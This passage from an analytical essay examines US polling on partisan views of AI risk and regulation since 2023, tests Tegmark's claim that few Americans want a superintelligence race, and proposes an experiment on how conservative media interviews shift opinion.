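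National polls are too imprecise to show whether one interview changed minds. Suppose 3 per cent of Republicans heard Tegmark on *War Room* and he made one in five of them more worried. Even that large an effect for one interview would raise the national figure for Republicans by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of even a large poll. Polls can still show which way each party has moved since 2023, which is relevant to Kaj Sotala's fear that liberals would warm to AI if attacking it became a conservative cause.

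### The parties changed places

The best series comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentages who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

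| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The share of Republicans worried about AI was 13 points higher than the share of Democrats in 2023, but 7 points lower in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties barely changed.

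Most of the fall in Republican concern came before the guests' main appearances. Republican concern had fallen to 50 per cent by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Soares, Miller and Tegmark all went on *War Room* in the following year, and the figure moved by one point, which could easily be chance. The interviews did not produce a visible rise in concern, though they may have helped to stop the fall, or it may have stopped by itself.

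Trump's return to office probably explains more. The Republican decline began before he won, but after he took office Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in that ability. By February 2026, the figures were 61 and 74 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, 57 per cent of MAGA supporters, the people most likely to watch Bannon, trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly, compared with 36 per cent of all voters.

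Bannon seems to have had even less success in turning Republicans against AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats held similar views of the companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had grown more favourable and Democrats much less so (The Washington Times, 2026), even though Bannon had spent part of that time calling the companies' leaders horsemen of the apocalypse.

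Nationalist attacks on AI did not make Democrats warm to it. Probably few liberals heard Miller's talk, so the polls don't show that Sotala was wrong about its effect on those who did. But the larger danger now may be that fear of AI becomes a Democratic cause and Republicans reject it for that reason, the reverse of what Sotala described.

AI is still less partisan than most issues. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. In each party, 22 per cent thought she would have done about the same on AI regulation, compared with only 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans on immigration.

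### What each party wants done

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, but the gap between them depends heavily on the question. It is small when pollsters ask about one proposal at a time, as in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It is tiny in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

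The partisan gap is wider on the pace of AI development, which the Associated Press and NORC asked about before the 2026 midterms (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) also shows a wide gap. The parties take opposite sides on international cooperation in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). A dash in the table means the sample size is missing.

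| Date | Source | Sample | Position | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Tech.co | — | Don't build until controllable | 83 | 84 |
| May 2026 | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 77 | 83 |
| May 2026 | Fox News | The same | Coordinate with other countries, instead of acting alone | About 40 | About 60 |
| July 2026 | Program for Public Consultation | — | Create a federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 79 | 85 |
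| Autumn 2026 | Scripps News | — | AI is developing too fast | About 50 | About 75 |
| October 2026 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more, instead of companies regulating themselves | 61 | 82 |

The Georgia poll began eight days after Trump and the AI companies signed their accord on self-policing, and it asked respondents to choose between government regulation and almost the same arrangement. Some Republicans may have answered according to their view of Trump, but three in five still disagreed with the policy he had just announced.

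The answers on other countries matter most to Tegmark and Miller, whose proposal requires a treaty. The Maryland researchers found large majorities in both parties for treaties regulating large-scale AI programs. Fox made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting alone, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. A Republican can like the idea of a treaty and still prefer independence when forced to choose. On that choice, Republican opinion is closer to Bannon's plan to cut China off than to his guests' proposal.

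### The claim that almost nobody wants a race

Tegmark told Beck that "less than 5% of Americans actually want a race to superintelligence," according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). The figure probably comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Tegmark's institute published the results three days before it released the October statement.

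Respondents had several answers to choose from on superhuman AI, the survey's term for superintelligence:

- 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it.
- About 34 per cent said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe.
- 16 per cent gave answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous.
- About 11 per cent said companies should develop it through normal business processes.
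- 5 per cent said companies should develop it as quickly as possible, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

Tegmark's figure is therefore about right, but the survey supports saying that 64 per cent of Americans oppose the race, the share who chose one of the first two answers. A listener might wrongly conclude that 95 per cent oppose it. That figure includes people who would leave superintelligence to normal business, who aren't asking for a race but aren't objecting to what the companies are doing either.

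Other polls also find very few people who want AI to move faster. In a Fox poll in January 2026, 6 per cent thought AI was moving too slowly, and a later Associated Press poll put the share at 8 per cent. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey in which 2.5 per cent said development was too slow, 49 per cent said it was too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 19 per cent were unsure.

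Support for rapid AI development is higher when the question mentions China. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", about four times Tegmark's figure. His opponents put this version of the question to the public.

Many people in the institute's survey were also forming an opinion on the spot. The pollster first described superhuman AI to respondents, mentioning benefits and risks, and said many researchers thought it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. Respondents then backed proposals that are hard to combine. Almost two thirds supported an immediate pause, but one of the three most popular approaches was to regulate AI like ordinary software, which companies can mostly release without permission. The survey is good evidence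 that people are uneasy about superintelligence, but weaker evidence of settled support for a ban.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation's claim that people rank extinction last rests on Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. In October, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

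Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six.

This method measures preferences between messages, so a theme can come last even if it worries most people. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* reports a poll in which 58 per cent feared that AI could put the future of humankind at risk, not far behind the 66 per cent who feared it would replace in-person relationships. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66 per cent called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and no other risk scored higher. People take the danger seriously when asked about it directly, but when they have to pick one concern, they choose something that affects their own lives more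 immediately.

Miller's decision to deal briefly with extinction and then turn to work and marriage fits these results well. The foundation also found that 69 per cent of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, so artificial girlfriends were a good subject for him to raise. Work may be a less useful subject than its score suggests. People in the foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

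Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety tests and audits that also cover catastrophic harms. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. They also argue that stark titles such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* trigger people's defences against thoughts of death, but they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

The study's most useful finding for a guest on *War Room* may be that messages about weapons of mass destruction worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The letter Bannon signed in May 2026 included a similar warning about AI that helps design bioweapons.

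### Whether the messenger matters

Some of these viewers trust professors less than the general public does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that the parties differed in whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though they were not polarised on AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, university researchers were the most trusted source on AI safety, but 29 per cent of conservatives trusted nobody, compared with about a fifth of all adults. Beck's endorsement could therefore do more than Tegmark's post at MIT to persuade some of these viewers.

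The main study of warnings about AI varied the message but not the speaker. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to WordDisk. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The University of Zurich reports that the warnings of catastrophe did not make people less alert to discrimination or misinformation. That partly answers Alex Hanna's complaint that talk of extinction takes attention away from other problems, though legislators' time is more limited than newspaper readers' capacity for worry.

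The closest evidence on trusted messengers comes from climate change. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) tested a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts, with 1,600 participants. The speakers included a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. The campaign raised Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, caused by people and harmful by several percentage points. The videos combined a trusted speaker with a suitable message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Unlike Miller, Tegmark and Soares don't resemble those speakers and would have to rely on the audience's trust in the host.

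In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer tested how the moral terms of a message affect environmental attitudes. One group of participants read about the harm that people do to nature, a second read about pollution as filth that contaminates the body, and a third read a history of neckties. The contamination message largely removed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Participants read only one message and answered a questionnaire immediately afterward, so the effect may not have lasted.

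The environmental message gave people a different reason to worry about the same danger, since dirty water is both disgusting and harmful. The nearest equivalent for AI is disgust at the idea of people merging with machines, a feeling Bannon and Blaze Media already encourage. That disgust might well lead conservatives to oppose implants and cyborgs, but this would do little to stop a superintelligence.

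Trump is also a trusted messenger for this audience, and he calls the danger a hoax. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) chose issues on which he had backed both the liberal and the conservative side at different times, and told people about one position or the other. Strong Republicans and people who approved of him tended to follow him in either direction. Viewers who hear Bannon and Trump disagree about AI have to choose between them, and polls since 2023 suggest that more Republicans have followed Trump.

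### A study that could settle it

Researchers could run an experiment to measure how the broadcasts affect opinion. Broockman and Kalla ran a harder one in 2020, paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. Some of the viewers' beliefs shifted by several points, but most of the change faded after they went back to Fox.

Tegmark's visit to Beck would make good material. Researchers would recruit people who already watch conservative programmes and randomly show them one of four videos:

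- the interview as Beck broadcast it
- the same interview without Beck's remarks about Altman and God
- Tegmark giving the same answers to a presenter whom the audience doesn't know
- a segment on another subject.

Comparing the first two videos would isolate the effect of the host's restatement, and comparing the second and third would show what Beck's presence adds. The fourth would serve as a baseline. The researchers should ask viewers how likely they think extinction is, whom they blame, and whether they would support a ban that also bound American companies. If viewers came away angrier at Altman but no more supportive of a ban, they would have picked up Beck's version rather than Tegmark's. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later and check who had signed a petition.

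The study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent. Asking participants their opinions beforehand would reduce that number.

Testing Sotala's fear would require a separate, much cheaper experiment on Democrats. Researchers could show them all the October statement and tell a random half that Bannon and Beck signed it. If support were lower in that half, advocates would know roughly how many Democrats the two men's signatures drive away.
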